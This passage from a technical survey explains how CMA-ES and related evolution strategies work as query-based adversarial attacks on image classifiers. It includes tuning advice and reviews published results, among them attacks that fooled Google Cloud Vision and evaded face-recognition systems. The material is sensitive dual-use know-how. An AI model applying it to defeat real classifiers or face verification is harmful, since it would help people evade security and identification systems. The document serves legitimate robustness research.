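where t is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. J is smooth, although the score itself jumps. Moving the mean a little closer to the threshold sends slightly more samples over it, and J rises at a rate of 3.5.

The slope depends on how widely the algorithm samples:

| Standard deviation s | Samples that cross | Slope of J |
|---|---|---|
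| 0.01 | 0.00003% | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 16% | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 0.8 |

Moving the mean changes the number of samples that cross the threshold most when s equals the distance from the mean to the threshold. With a much smaller s, the search gets almost as little information as ZOO does from finite differences. With a much larger s, the samples are so spread out that moving the mean barely changes how many cross.

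The average covers a neighbourhood, so it can be high at a point that is not adversarial. When the mean is still 0.05 short of the threshold, almost a third of the candidates already succeed. The attacker should therefore save every successful candidate during the search, as with PGD.

### Why only the ranking matters

After sorting the candidates, CMA-ES discards their scores. If the best candidate in the worked example had scored two million instead of 2, the new mean and matrix would be the same. Hansen calls this property invariance to order-preserving transformations. Replacing the score f with any strictly increasing function of f leaves the search unchanged.

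An attacker can therefore use either the cross-entropy loss or minus the probability of the correct class and get the same search, since both rank candidates in the same order. Multiplying all the logits by ten does not affect an attack that uses the CW loss. With cross-entropy and more than two classes, it can reorder some candidates, because it changes how much the less likely classes contribute to the loss.

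Invariance doesn't help when numerical rounding has made the scores identical, as with the earlier logits of (110, 0, 0). Nearby candidates then all tie, so ranking them provides no information unless the attacker can see the logits and use the CW loss.

A drawback of ignoring magnitudes is that CMA-ES gives the best candidate the usual 22% weight even when that candidate does far better than the rest, whereas an algorithm that used the actual scores could follow it almost exclusively. But ignoring magnitudes also keeps one freak score from throwing the search far off course.

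### Natural evolution strategies

Natural evolution strategies (NES) arrive at a similar algorithm by a different route. They treat the average score over the search distribution as the function to maximise, and estimate its gradient from samples. For the mean, with p as the density of the distribution,

$$\nabla_m\,\mathbb E[f(x)]=\mathbb E\big[f(x)\,\nabla_m\log p(x)\big]=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,C^{-1}\,\mathbb E\big[f(x)(x-m)\big]$$

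We differentiate p, a smooth bell curve, and not f, so f can be a decision tree, a label or anything else that returns a number. In the threshold example, the 31% of samples that cross the threshold have moved by 0.114 on average, so the slope is 0.31 × 0.114 / 0.1² ≈ 3.5, as before.

This ordinary gradient depends on how one describes the distribution. The natural gradient corrects for this by measuring the size of a change by how much it alters the distribution, and for that it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. For the mean of a normal distribution, the inverse is σ²C, which cancels the factor in front and leaves

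$$\mathbb E\big[f(x)(x-m)\big]$$

This is an average of the steps weighted by their scores. Replacing the scores with rank-based weights gives the CMA-ES recombination step. The same calculation for the covariance matrix gives $\mathbb E[f(x)(yy^\top-C)]$, which has the form of the rank-μ update. So CMA-ES without the evolution paths is a kind of NES.

de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues (2026), in *The Modular CMA-ES*, describe exponential NES, a version that updates a full matrix, as a principled alternative to CMA-ES without the paths. In their tests it was somewhat slower overall, though it often needed the fewest evaluations on four of the 24 test functions. They had paired it with the step-size rule of CMA-ES, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

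### What the covariance matrix learns

The Hessian of a function is its matrix of second derivatives. Suppose the function to minimise is

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\,(100x_1^2+x_2^2)$$

A quadratic function whose Hessian H is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1, is much steeper along x₁ than along x₂. An algorithm with a single noise size has to take small steps in both directions because of the steepness in x₁, so it progresses slowly along x₂. If the covariance matrix C equals the inverse of H, with 0.01 and 1 on the diagonal, the samples have standard deviations of 0.1 along x₁ and 1 along x₂, and the problem becomes as easy as one with the same curvature in every direction.

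On quadratic functions like this, C approaches a multiple of $H^{-1}$. Quasi-Newton methods such as L-BFGS build a similar approximation, but they need gradients. Hansen says that intuition and experiments strongly support the inverse Hessian as the best choice of C, but that a rigorous proof is missing.

The relation is less informative about attacks on images than about ordinary optimisation. Within a small budget, a network's loss is often closer to linear than to quadratic, and the best perturbation lies on the edge of the allowed set. When the loss is nearly linear, CMA-ES stretches C along the direction of increasing loss and increases σ until it reaches the budget limit, as in the worked example.

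### Keeping candidates within the budget

A normal distribution is unbounded, so many candidates break an L-infinity budget. With a starting σ of 0.6ε and a mean of zero, about 10% of the values in each candidate fall outside [−ε, ε]. Redrawing the whole candidate until it fits would never finish, because the probability that all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 perturbation fall inside this range is about 10⁻¹³⁴.

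Clipping the values, as PGD does, is simple but upsets the updates. CMA-ES assumes that its candidates follow the distribution it drew them from, and Hansen warns that repaired ones can make the step size diverge or shrink too fast. One of his remedies is to score the clipped candidate but keep the unclipped one for the updates, with a penalty for the distance between them:

$$f_{\text{penalised}}(x)=f(x_{\text{clipped}})+\alpha\,\|x-x_{\text{clipped}}\|^2$$

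If the attacker maximises the loss, the penalty is subtracted. The constant α should make differences in penalty about as large as differences in score, so the search again depends on the size of the scores and not only on their ranks. De Nobel and colleagues instead let the user clip a candidate, and their code recalculates y and z from the clipped candidate before updating the distribution.

Hansen (2008), in *CMA-ES with Two-Point Step-Size Adaptation*, suggests a way to set σ that should be less sensitive to such repairs. After moving the mean, the algorithm tests one point a little farther along the same line and one a little way back. σ grows if the farther point scores better and shrinks otherwise. This takes two extra queries per generation. In exploratory tests, neither rule was clearly better, and their speeds rarely differed by more than a factor of two.

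The candidates should be in pixel units, for the same reasons as in PGD. An attacker who searches over normalised values instead can get the same search by converting the limits and setting each starting diagonal entry of C to 1/s², where s is the standard deviation of that entry's channel.

### Ties and flat regions

If the threshold is 0.3 away and the samples have a standard deviation of 0.1, only one sample in 740 crosses it, so a batch of 28 has a 96% chance of containing none that do. When that happens, all the candidates tie and sorting puts them in an arbitrary order. The mean m then takes a random step, although on average m, C and the logarithm of σ do not change. The search can wander across a flat region this way, but nothing guides it towards the edge.

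To escape a flat region, Hansen's sample program increases the step size σ by at least 22% when the best score equals the score 70% of the way down the ranking, and it prints a warning. He considers it better in practice to stop and reformulate the objective. When the target returns only labels, for example, the new objective could rank candidates by their distance to the decision boundary.

Tanabe (2026), in *Quantitative Performance Analysis of Stopping Criteria for CMA-ES*, explains that pycma, the standard Python library, by default ends a run after a single generation in which the best score equals the score at the 75th percentile. This is a sensible sign of convergence on smooth test functions. On a tree ensemble, it can end the attack in the first generation, so an attacker has to raise the limit on the number of such generations. An early stop does not show that the model is robust.

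### No guarantee of the best perturbation

CMA-ES can also settle on a local optimum. Hansen states that step-size control doesn't prevent this, although it does stop the search from converging too early on a slope. A larger λ usually makes the search more global but slower. A common policy is to restart with twice as many candidates each time. Another policy alternates between large batches and smaller ones of random size.

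Two of pycma's stopping rules are not rank-invariant, even though the search is. They look for negligible changes in the score by comparing actual values with limits of 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹². Tanabe ran pycma on 24 standard test functions, let each run continue after a rule had triggered, and found that these two often triggered before the search had completely stalled. An attack that maximises a wrong class's probability can trigger them while that probability is still around 10⁻¹³, even though the candidates still have a clear order. Using the logarithm of the probability avoids this.

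### The cost of a full matrix

A symmetric n × n matrix has (n² + n)/2 free entries.

| Image | Values, n | Free entries in C | Full matrix at 8 bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 grey-scale | 784 | 307,720 | 4.9 MB |
| 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 4.7 million | 75 MB |
| 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 11.3 billion | 181 GB |

*LM-CMA* (2015), which proposes a limited-memory version of CMA-ES, says that the covariance matrix becomes impossible to store efficiently above 10,000 variables. That limit is too low today, because the matrix takes 0.8 GB at 10,000 variables, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Storage is still a problem at the size of an ImageNet photograph, especially since the algorithm also needs the matrix B, which is just as large.

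Computing time grows even faster, because finding B and D takes time proportional to n³. Hansen's code repeats this step only occasionally, about every 21 generations for CIFAR-10, which brings the average down to about n² per candidate. The timing formula he quotes for a 2.5 GHz Pentium 4, an old desktop processor, gives 0.3 seconds per candidate for CIFAR-10 and 11 minutes for a 224×224 colour image. Current machines are much faster, but the ratio between the two times would be similar.

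For a CIFAR-10 attack, the number of queries is a tighter limit than memory or time. With the default learning rates, and ignoring the negative weights, the initial matrix takes about 650,000 generations, or 18 million queries for one image, to lose 63% of its weight. After 10,000 queries, the initial matrix has lost about 0.05% of its weight. CMA-ES can use the evolution path to find a single useful direction much sooner. For functions with one dominant axis, Hansen reports that the evaluations needed grow only in proportion to n. But an attack with a realistic query limit will end long before C captures how thousands of pixels interact.

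The mean also moves slowly. If the loss is exactly linear, with 28 candidates and 3,072 variables, a typical step moves the mean about 1.25σ along the gradient and about 19.5σ at right angles to it. The cosine between the step and the gradient is therefore only about 0.06. Many such steps still make progress, because the sideways parts mostly cancel while the uphill parts add up. With white-box access, one backward pass would have given the exact gradient direction.

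Both problems get easier with fewer variables, which is why attackers often search over coarse tiles instead of single pixels.

### Diagonal CMA-ES

Ros and Hansen (2008), in *A Simple Modification in CMA-ES Achieving Linear Time and Space Complexity*, keep only the diagonal of the covariance matrix C, so the algorithm samples each variable independently with its own variance. For a 224×224 colour image, this means storing 150,528 variances, or 1.2 MB, and no eigenvectors.

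The algorithm can also learn faster because it has fewer free entries to learn. If the learning rate rose in proportion to the drop in free entries, CIFAR-10 would need about 425 generations, or 12,000 queries, instead of 650,000 generations.

The diagonal version can't represent variables that should move together. In the worked example it would keep the 0.95 and 1.00 and lose the 0.10, which was the useful part. Rotating the earlier quadratic function by 45 degrees shows how much can be lost:

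$$H^{-1}=\begin{bmatrix}0.505&0.495\\0.495&0.505\end{bmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are equal, so the best diagonal matrix is a multiple of the identity. With that matrix, the algorithm would sample in a circle, although the function is 100 times more curved in one direction than in the other.

De Nobel and colleagues tested diagonal CMA-ES on a steep ellipsoid in up to 40 dimensions. It did well when the ellipsoid's axes matched the variables and poorly on a rotated copy. Ros and Hansen had earlier found that, above 100 dimensions, their diagonal version needed fewer evaluations than full CMA-ES even on the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley in which the variables interact. The two findings are compatible because a matrix that can represent the interactions is of little use if the search ends before the algorithm has learned them. Ros's *Benchmarking sep-CMA-ES on the BBOB-2009 Function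 Testbed* reports that a version whose time and memory use is only partly linear solved 17 of 24 functions in 20 dimensions, with restarts and growing batches.

The diagonal version is a crude model of the problem because the pixels in an image classifier interact. But after a few thousand queries per image, a full covariance matrix has barely changed from the identity, so the diagonal version probably performs almost as well.

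### The (1+1) variant

The (1+1) version is based on the simplest evolution strategy, which keeps one parent, draws one new candidate from a normal distribution around it, and replaces the parent if the candidate is better. The version that de Nobel and colleagues implement updates the covariance matrix C using only successful candidates and adjusts σ to keep the success rate near 2/11. Fixing C = I gives a simpler method that stores no matrix.

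Each query can improve the current solution immediately, without waiting for a batch of 28, and the search never loses its best result. This suits an attacker with few queries. But the method does badly on flat regions if it counts ties as failures. With σ = 0.1 and a threshold 0.1 away, 16% of candidates cross the threshold. This is below 2/11, so σ tends to shrink, which makes the next candidates even less likely to cross, and σ shrinks again.

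Keeping the best result is also a weakness when scores are noisy. If a randomised classifier happens to give one candidate a very good score, that candidate can remain the parent long after the search has tried and discarded better ones, unless the attacker scores it again. Standard CMA-ES replaces its whole batch every generation, so a lucky score affects it only briefly.

### Current implementations

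Tanabe's tests used pycma 4.4.4, a library that Hansen maintains. PyPop, another Python library, includes a diagonal version of CMA-ES. De Nobel and colleagues built a framework that splits the algorithm into 14 interchangeable parts, which can form more than 14 million variants, including the diagonal and (1+1) versions.

They also compared ways of avoiding the slow eigenvector calculation. One method directly updates a triangular matrix $A$ with $AA^\top=C$. It ran faster than pycma at every size they timed, from 2 to 1,000 variables, and needed about as many evaluations as the standard method on most test functions. It still stores a full triangle of numbers, so it doesn't solve the memory problem for large photographs.

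Defaults differ slightly between implementations. The formula that de Nobel and colleagues print for $c_\sigma$ has a 3 where Hansen's has a 5, which changes the value from 0.28 to 0.32 for ten variables and makes almost no difference for images. Stopping rules and the treatment of out-of-range candidates can matter much more, so anyone publishing an attack should report both, along with the library and version used.

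## Evolution-strategy attacks on image classifiers (2018–2026)

An attacker using an evolution strategy on an image has to decide what number the search should improve, which variables it may change, how to keep the result within the perturbation budget and when to stop. These decisions are not part of CMA-ES, and in the published experiments they matter about as much as the algorithm.

### Turning an attack into a search

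A score-based attack on a 224×224 colour image under an L-infinity budget might go like this:

1. Take a coarse grid of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers as the search variables, all starting at zero.
2. Draw a batch of candidate grids from the search distribution.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image by repeating every value over a tile of 7 × 7 pixels.
4. Bring the values within the budget, add them to the image, and clip the sum to [0, 1].
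5. Query the classifier and compute each candidate's fitness, the score that the search tries to raise.
6. Stop if a candidate gets the wrong label or the queries run out. Otherwise, update the distribution and return to step 2.

The fitness is usually the cross-entropy loss for the correct class or, in a targeted attack, the negative of the loss for the target class. The loss for the correct class doesn't depend on which wrong class gains probability, so Meunier and colleagues also tried a margin, the highest probability among the wrong classes minus the probability of the correct one. They call the results comparable, but success rates were higher with the margin in all eight configurations they tested. The average number of queries was also 9% to 32% lower in the six configurations that didn't restrict the search to ±ε.

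For the budget, the simplest method is to clip each value to [−ε, ε]. The alternative is to let the search variable τ take any value and set

$$\delta=\varepsilon\tanh(\tau)$$

When ε = 0.05, a τ of 0.5 gives a change of 0.023 and a τ of −1.2 gives −0.042. No candidate can exceed the budget, so CMA-ES needs no repairs or penalties. However, δ reaches ε only when τ is infinite, and the best perturbations lie mostly at the edge of the budget, so the search has to keep moving outwards. This favours algorithms that can increase their step size quickly. Meunier and colleagues also tested a version that allows only −ε and +ε. In that version, the search variables set the probability of each sign, and the attack draws the signs at random.

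If the attacker searches over normalised values, the bounds and the starting σ both have to change. With ε = 0.05 and the usual ImageNet standard deviations, the bounds are ±0.218 in red, ±0.223 in green and ±0.222 in blue. A starting σ of 0.6ε becomes 0.131, 0.134 and 0.133. Converting the bounds but leaving σ at 0.03 makes the initial search about 4.4 times too narrow, which CMA-ES may need hundreds of generations to correct. Searching over a variable u between −1 and 1 is easier, with εu/s as the normalised perturbation, where s is the channel's standard deviation. The starting σ is then 0.6 for every channel and dataset. With tanh, the perturbation is (ε/s)tanh(τ), and σ can start at 1 whatever the normalisation.

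### Why tiles help

Meunier and colleagues credit tiling to the designers of an earlier attack called Bandits, who noticed that the loss has similar derivatives at neighbouring pixels. A linear approximation shows why this matters. Let g be the input gradient. Random changes of ±ε to every pixel separately shift the loss by a typical amount of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

With one random sign per tile T, the typical shift is

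$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_T\Big(\sum_{i\in T}g_i\Big)^2}$$

The second shift is seven times the first if the 49 derivatives in each 7 × 7 tile are equal, and about the same size if they are unrelated. Tiling therefore makes random trials more informative, as well as reducing the number of variables. But it also limits the largest shift an attack can achieve, because a tile can't match a gradient that changes sign inside it.

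### NES as a gradient estimator

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used NES for a narrower purpose. They ran PGD and replaced the gradient with an estimate from queries. For a target class t with probability $P_t$, they drew random normal vectors $u_i$ and computed

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\Big(P_t(x+\sigma u_i)-P_t(x-\sigma u_i)\Big)$$

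They then took a step along the sign of ĝ, with momentum, and projected the result back into the perturbation budget. The sampling distribution kept the same width and shape throughout, so, as they point out, this is a finite-difference method that uses random directions instead of single pixels.

The attack targeted Inception v3, with ε = 0.05, a population of 50 and σ = 0.001. The 50 samples form 25 pairs, so each gradient estimate uses 25 random directions. For an image with 268,203 values, such an estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with the true gradient. If the derivatives follow a bell curve, each step gains about 1% of what a white-box sign step of the same size would. The attack still worked because it could take hundreds of steps.

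| What the attacker sees | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The first two rows are based on 1,000 images and the last on 100, all with random target classes. The attacks in the last two rows start from a picture of the target class and gradually shrink the allowed distance from the original, while keeping the target class ranked first. When only labels are available, the attack makes 50 slightly noisy copies of an image and uses the share that receive the target label in place of the missing probability, so each gradient estimate takes 2,500 queries. One commercial image classifier charged $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, which were free. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 with probabilities and about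 $6,500 with labels alone.

Ilyas and colleagues also made the Google Cloud Vision service label a photograph of skiers "dog" at ε = 0.1. The service returned scores for only some classes, and those scores were not probabilities. This single example shows that the attack can work on a commercial system, but it is little evidence of how often it does.

The small σ makes the method poorly suited to classifiers whose outputs change in jumps, for the same reason that ZOO's finite differences are. A standard deviation of 0.001 is about a quarter of one pixel level, so rounding to 8 bits would erase 95% of the pixel changes in each trial image sampled around the original.

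### CMA-ES against Inception v3

Meunier and colleagues used evolution strategies to search for the perturbation directly instead of estimating gradients. They attacked 10,000 correctly classified images at ε = 0.05, with up to 10,000 queries per image. Their main baselines were Bandits and the parsimonious attack, which searches over patterns of +ε and −ε.

Their average query counts evidently leave out failed attacks. One method averaged 466 queries with a 4.8% failure rate, but failures at the 10,000-query limit would alone have added 480 to the average. Leaving out failures makes attacks that fail on hard images look more efficient than they are, so the last column below recalculates the averages with each failure counted as 10,000 queries. This assumes that the rivals' published averages also exclude failures.

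| Attack | Tiles per side | Success | Average queries | With failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 50 | 95.1% | 995 | 1,436 |
| Parsimonious | – | 98.4% | 702 | 851 |
| (1+1)-ES, Cauchy noise | 50 | 97.3% | 510 | 766 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 50 | 98.7% | 623 | 745 |
| Full CMA-ES | 50 | 99.2% | 630 | 705 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, only ±ε | 30 | 97.7% | 424 | 644 |

Full CMA-ES had the highest success rate, less than one percentage point above the parsimonious attack. Cauchy noise produces very large values far more often than normal noise, so it suits the tanh encoding, where the best τ is often at infinity. The same (1+1)-ES with normal noise succeeded on only 92.8% of images.

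In the targeted test on 1,000 images, with a limit of 100,000 queries, full CMA-ES and the parsimonious attack both succeeded every time, averaging 6,662 and 7,184 queries respectively. CMA-ES therefore used 522 fewer queries on average, or 7%, rather than the 800 fewer claimed in the abstract. Its median was 4,692, well under half the 11,550 that Ilyas and colleagues needed on the same network at the same budget, but with different images. Diagonal CMA-ES succeeded on 94.0% of images and the (1+1)-ES on 83.2%.

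The covariance matrix probably contributed almost nothing to this. The search has 7,500 variables (50 × 50 tiles in three colour channels), for which the default batch is 30 candidates, so an untargeted attack of 630 queries lasts 21 generations. With default learning rates, the initial matrix loses less than 0.001% of its weight in that time, and less than 0.01% in an average targeted attack. The evolution path may have stretched the distribution slightly in one direction, but most of the progress must have come from averaging the better half of each batch and adjusting σ.

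### How far random noise gets

Some of these attacks succeeded without any search. Meunier and colleagues found that a single random pattern of ±ε tiles often fools a network at ε = 0.05. The same number of tiles worked best across the several network designs and noise levels they tested.

Diagonal CMA-ES restricted to ±ε starts with a batch of 29 candidates, all of them random tiled noise. Its median query count on Inception v3 was 20, so at least half its successes came before the first update. On VGG-16, an older ImageNet network, the median was 2.

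Pure random search through the tanh encoding, however, fooled only 38% of images in up to 10,000 queries, usually within the first few, so random noise doesn't explain the high success rates. The random search's perturbations used about 63% of the budget, measured by root-mean-square, so noise at exactly ±ε would do better. The remaining images need a search that learns from its results, and comparisons between algorithms are most informative at budgets where random noise rarely works.

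At ε = 0.03, CMA-ES succeeded on 96.7% of images and the parsimonious attack on 95.7%. At ε = 0.01, the rates were nearly equal, at 80.4% for CMA-ES and 80.3% for the parsimonious attack, though CMA-ES still used about 9% fewer queries.

The order reversed on a CIFAR-10 network that Meunier and colleagues had adversarially trained. With a perturbation budget of 8/256 and up to 20,000 queries, the parsimonious attack succeeded on 42% of 1,000 images and full CMA-ES on 40.2%. That difference of 18 images is too small to show that one attack is stronger, but the parsimonious attack also used fewer queries, 1,130 on average against at least 1,676.

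Both beat a white-box attack, 20 steps of PGD, which fooled 36%. Meunier and colleagues describe that figure as the state of the art for white-box attacks, but an attacker who has the gradient can do much better. AutoAttack fooled the 2017 PGD-trained network on about 49% of the images that the network had classified correctly.

### Three strategies on ResNet-50

Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, compared CMA-ES, NES and a (1+1)-ES on three ImageNet networks. They used the 32 × 32 × 3 grid described above, cross-entropy fitness, clipping to ±ε and a limit of 10,000 queries, and stopped each attack at the first success. These are the untargeted success rates on ResNet-50:

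| ε | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.5% |
| 0.03 | 48.6% | 71.0% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.07 | 86.4% | 96.6% | 100% |
| 0.09 | 95.3% | 98.9% | 100% |

At ε = 0.05, the median number of queries was 17 for the (1+1)-ES, 19 for NES and 21 for CMA-ES. CMA-ES drew batches of 25, so it had fooled half the images before its first update. Its lead was largest at ε = 0.01, where its median was 1,276 queries and it usually needed many updates. In targeted attacks, CMA-ES succeeded on 77.1% of images, the (1+1)-ES on 6.2% and NES on 4.2%. Qiu and colleagues don't state the budget alongside those figures.

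The CMA-ES result is credible, since Meunier and colleagues also had success rates near 100% at ε = 0.05, but the results for the two methods compared with it are much less credible.

The NES attack had a population of one, so it had no second sample to compare with when judging whether a direction raised or lowered the loss. If the loss is about 2 and a trial changes it by 0.01, the plain NES formula multiplies the random vector by 2.01 after a good trial and 1.99 after a bad one. The search moves towards the trial point either way. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this by sampling in pairs, and half their targeted attacks on Inception v3 succeeded within 11,550 queries, slightly more than the limit here. The 4.2% success rate therefore applies to this configuration, not to NES in general.

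The (1+1)-ES also did far better in Meunier and colleagues' tests, where their Cauchy version fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images at ε = 0.05, compared with 70.7% in Qiu and colleagues' tests. Part of the difference may come from how the search starts. Qiu and colleagues drew the initial values from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If these were in the same units as ε, clipping to ±0.05 put 96% of them exactly on the limits. A variable that starts at 1 then has to fall below 0.05 before the image changes, so small steps mostly have no effect. The query counts fit this explanation, since the search either succeeded early or got stuck. When it succeeded on ResNet-50, it took 88.5 queries on average, yet it failed on 29% of images after 10,000.

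Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES did better because it had a real population, but say this needs more investigation. A fairer test would give all three algorithms the same encoding, a sensible starting σ and, for NES, enough samples to compare.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues released Square Attack soon after the work by Meunier and colleagues. Its design suggests that an untargeted attack may not need an evolution strategy. The attack starts from vertical stripes of ±ε. At each step it picks a square at a random position, sets the perturbation there to +ε or −ε at random in each colour channel, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. The attack has no search distribution, covariance matrix or adaptive step size.

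Andriushchenko and colleagues reported a 99.7% success rate on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05, with successful attacks averaging 197 queries. Full CMA-ES needed 630 queries for a 99.2% success rate. The tests used different images, but the threefold difference in queries is too large for that to explain.

Square Attack is designed to change whole blocks of pixels and stay at the edge of the perturbation budget, both of which had proved useful in the other experiments. CMA-ES would have to learn both within a few dozen generations. Square Attack's advantage may be smaller for targeted attacks, where random noise rarely succeeds and the search has to run longer.

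### When the attacker sees only the label

With hard-label access, the usual fitness is distance. The attacker minimises

$$F(x')=\|x'-x\|_2+\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x' \text{ is misclassified}\\ M & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where M is very large or infinite. The search has to start at or find a misclassified image, and then moves closer to the original while keeping the wrong label.

CMA-ES needs only a ranking of the candidates, so people can judge how close each one is to the original image, in place of a distance formula. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), people pick the candidates that look closest, and CMA-ES updates its distribution from their choices.

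Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, used a (1+1)-CMA-ES with a diagonal covariance matrix. To make a system fail to recognise someone, they started from random noise. To impersonate someone, they started from that person's photograph. Each query then tests one candidate:

1. Draw random noise on a 45 × 45 × 3 grid, with a standard deviation of 1% of the current distance to the original.
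2. Keep a twentieth of the values and set the rest to zero. Variables with a larger variance in C are more likely to be kept.
3. Enlarge the grid smoothly to 112×112 pixels.
4. Add a small pull towards the original image.
5. Accept the result if it is still misclassified and closer to the original. If so, update C.

The fourth step, the pull toward the original, is essential because random noise in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the line back to the original, so it nearly always increases the distance. Dong and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance of an improvement without the pull. The bound is about 1 in 35,000 for noise on all 37,632 values of a face image, with C = I and the standard deviation above. They adjust the strength of the pull so that about a fifth of the candidates succeed.

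They compared the attack with the Boundary Attack and Cheng and colleagues' attack on 500 pairs of faces. The results below are for avoiding recognition by ArcFace, one of three face-recognition networks they tested. Changes are given as root-mean-square levels out of 255, converted from the mean squared errors they reported.

| Queries | (1+1)-CMA-ES | Cheng and colleagues | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
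| 1,000 | 13.5 | 31.2 | 39.5 |
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 18.7 | 32.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 13.0 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

At 5,000 queries, the attack by Dong and colleagues changes pixels about six times less than the next best attack. They describe their distortions as about 30 times smaller, which is true of squared error. With 100,000 queries, the Boundary Attack produces distortions almost as small as theirs.

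They also tested each part of the method separately, at 10,000 queries. On ArcFace, adapting the covariance matrix reduced the distortion only from 5.2 levels to 5.0. Selecting a subset of the variables brought it to 4.1, and the complete method, which adds the coarse grid, reached 1.8. The grid again accounted for most of the reduction, but making it too coarse, at 15 × 15 × 3, left relatively large distortions.

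Tencent's commercial face-verification service was harder to fool. After 10,000 queries on each of ten pairs, the average distortion was 12.9 levels, compared with 1.6 for the same kind of attack on ArcFace. The Boundary Attack and the attack by Cheng and colleagues both needed distortions of about 33 levels.

### Using a population with labels

*EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) uses a diagonal CMA-ES to search over all 150,528 values of a 224×224 image instead of a coarse grid. It samples a batch of candidates around a point on the decision boundary, then moves towards the misclassified ones and away from the correctly classified ones. A binary search along the line to the original image brings the point back to the boundary. HopSkipJump, a strong hard-label attack from 2019, also estimates a direction from the labels of nearby samples, but it doesn't learn a covariance matrix.

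These are the average L2 distances over 50 images after 30,000 queries:

| Network | EvolBA | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 3.09 | 3.28 | 3.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.52 | 3.07 | 4.28 |
| Inception v3 | 1.85 | 31.48 | 2.05 |
| ViT | 3.08 | 3.37 | 3.65 |

HopSkipJump's result on Inception v3 differs so much from the others that a fault in the set-up seems likely. On the other networks, EvolBA did better in two comparisons, by 6% to 9%, and worse in one, by 15%. At 2,000 queries, HopSkipJump was ahead in all three; on VGG19, its distance was 16.1, against 20.3 for EvolBA. Some EvolBA variants start from an image whose fine detail comes from a fractal pattern instead of starting from noise, which helps mainly early in the attack.

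The starting σ mattered more than anything else Tajima and Ono tuned. On ten test images, the final distance was 60.5 with σ = 1, 5.3 with σ = 0.01 and 2.4 with σ = 0.001. Reducing σ further made little difference. The samples have to be close enough to the boundary for their labels to indicate its orientation.

In 2026, Duwe, Münz and Hoos, in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, started from the original image instead of from a misclassified one. Their attack, DACES, holds the mean of the search at zero perturbation and increases σ every generation until a candidate gets a wrong label. Only then does the normal diagonal CMA-ES begin. This addresses the problem of ties. Among correctly classified candidates, the fitness would favour the smallest perturbation and pull the search in the wrong direction. (They say that one misclassified candidate in a batch of 23 is enough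 to end this phase. With their printed threshold of 95% it would take two, because 22 out of 23 is 95.7%.)

DACES also queries only some of its candidates, which allows 80% more generations for the same number of queries. An attacker can compute half of the fitness, the distance, without querying the classifier.

Duwe and colleagues report the best average results across their ImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks. They also measured running time, which most work on hard-label attacks ignores. On ImageNet, DACES took 25 seconds per attack, compared with 75 for the next fastest method and 301 for the (1+1)-CMA-ES of Dong and colleagues. A graphics processor can classify a whole batch of candidates at once, but a (1+1) method needs the result for each candidate before it can draw the next. On CIFAR-100, DACES was only 0.2 seconds faster than the next fastest method. EvolBA had used a population-based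 CMA-ES with hard labels two years earlier, although Duwe and colleagues believed they were the first to do so.

### Direct tests on classifiers without a gradient

So far in this section, every attacked network with a public design has been differentiable. Meunier, Qiu and their colleagues only withheld the gradient from the attack. Their results are good evidence about attacks on models whose internals are hidden, but they don't show that CMA-ES works on a model whose score is flat almost everywhere.

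Loshchilov, Glasmachers and Beyer (2017), in *Limited-Memory Matrix Adaptation for Large Scale Black-box Optimization*, trained a random forest of 1,000 trees on MNIST and attacked the 9,721 test digits that it classified correctly, with 1,000 queries each. The search minimised the gap between the share of trees voting for the right digit and the share voting for the runner-up until the label changed, then minimised the L2 distance to the original.

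Researchers have used MA-ES, a simplified CMA-ES that stores the square root of the covariance matrix, and LM-MA-ES, which stores 23 directions instead of a full matrix.

| Algorithm | Digits misclassified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MA-ES | 6,152 | 63.3% |
| LM-MA-ES | 6,321 | 65.0% |

So an evolution strategy can follow the votes of a forest even though the gradient is zero.

The objective set no budget and didn't require valid pixel values, so the success rates aren't comparable with any in the tables above. Loshchilov and colleagues describe the altered digits as visually indistinguishable from the originals but give no average distance. Such small changes may have worked because scikit-learn, which they used to build the forest, places each threshold midway between two neighbouring values in the training data. For a background pixel that is usually 0, the threshold can be less than one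 grey level away, and the search started with a σ of one grey level.

The other limit is that MA-ES, which adapts a full matrix, did only insignificantly better in a control experiment than a plain evolution strategy that adapts only σ. Loshchilov and colleagues call learning a 784 × 784 matrix from 1,000 queries "a hopeless undertaking". The version with 23 directions can learn much faster, and it reached a better objective value than MA-ES on 7,171 of the digits. These results support using an evolution strategy on a forest, but give no reason to prefer full CMA-ES.

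The (1+1)-ES that Meunier and colleagues used might suit decision trees well, though they tested it only on neural networks. It doubles the step size σ when the new candidate is at least as good as the old one and multiplies σ by about 0.84 when it is worse. A tie therefore counts as a success, so on a plateau σ keeps growing until the search reaches an edge.

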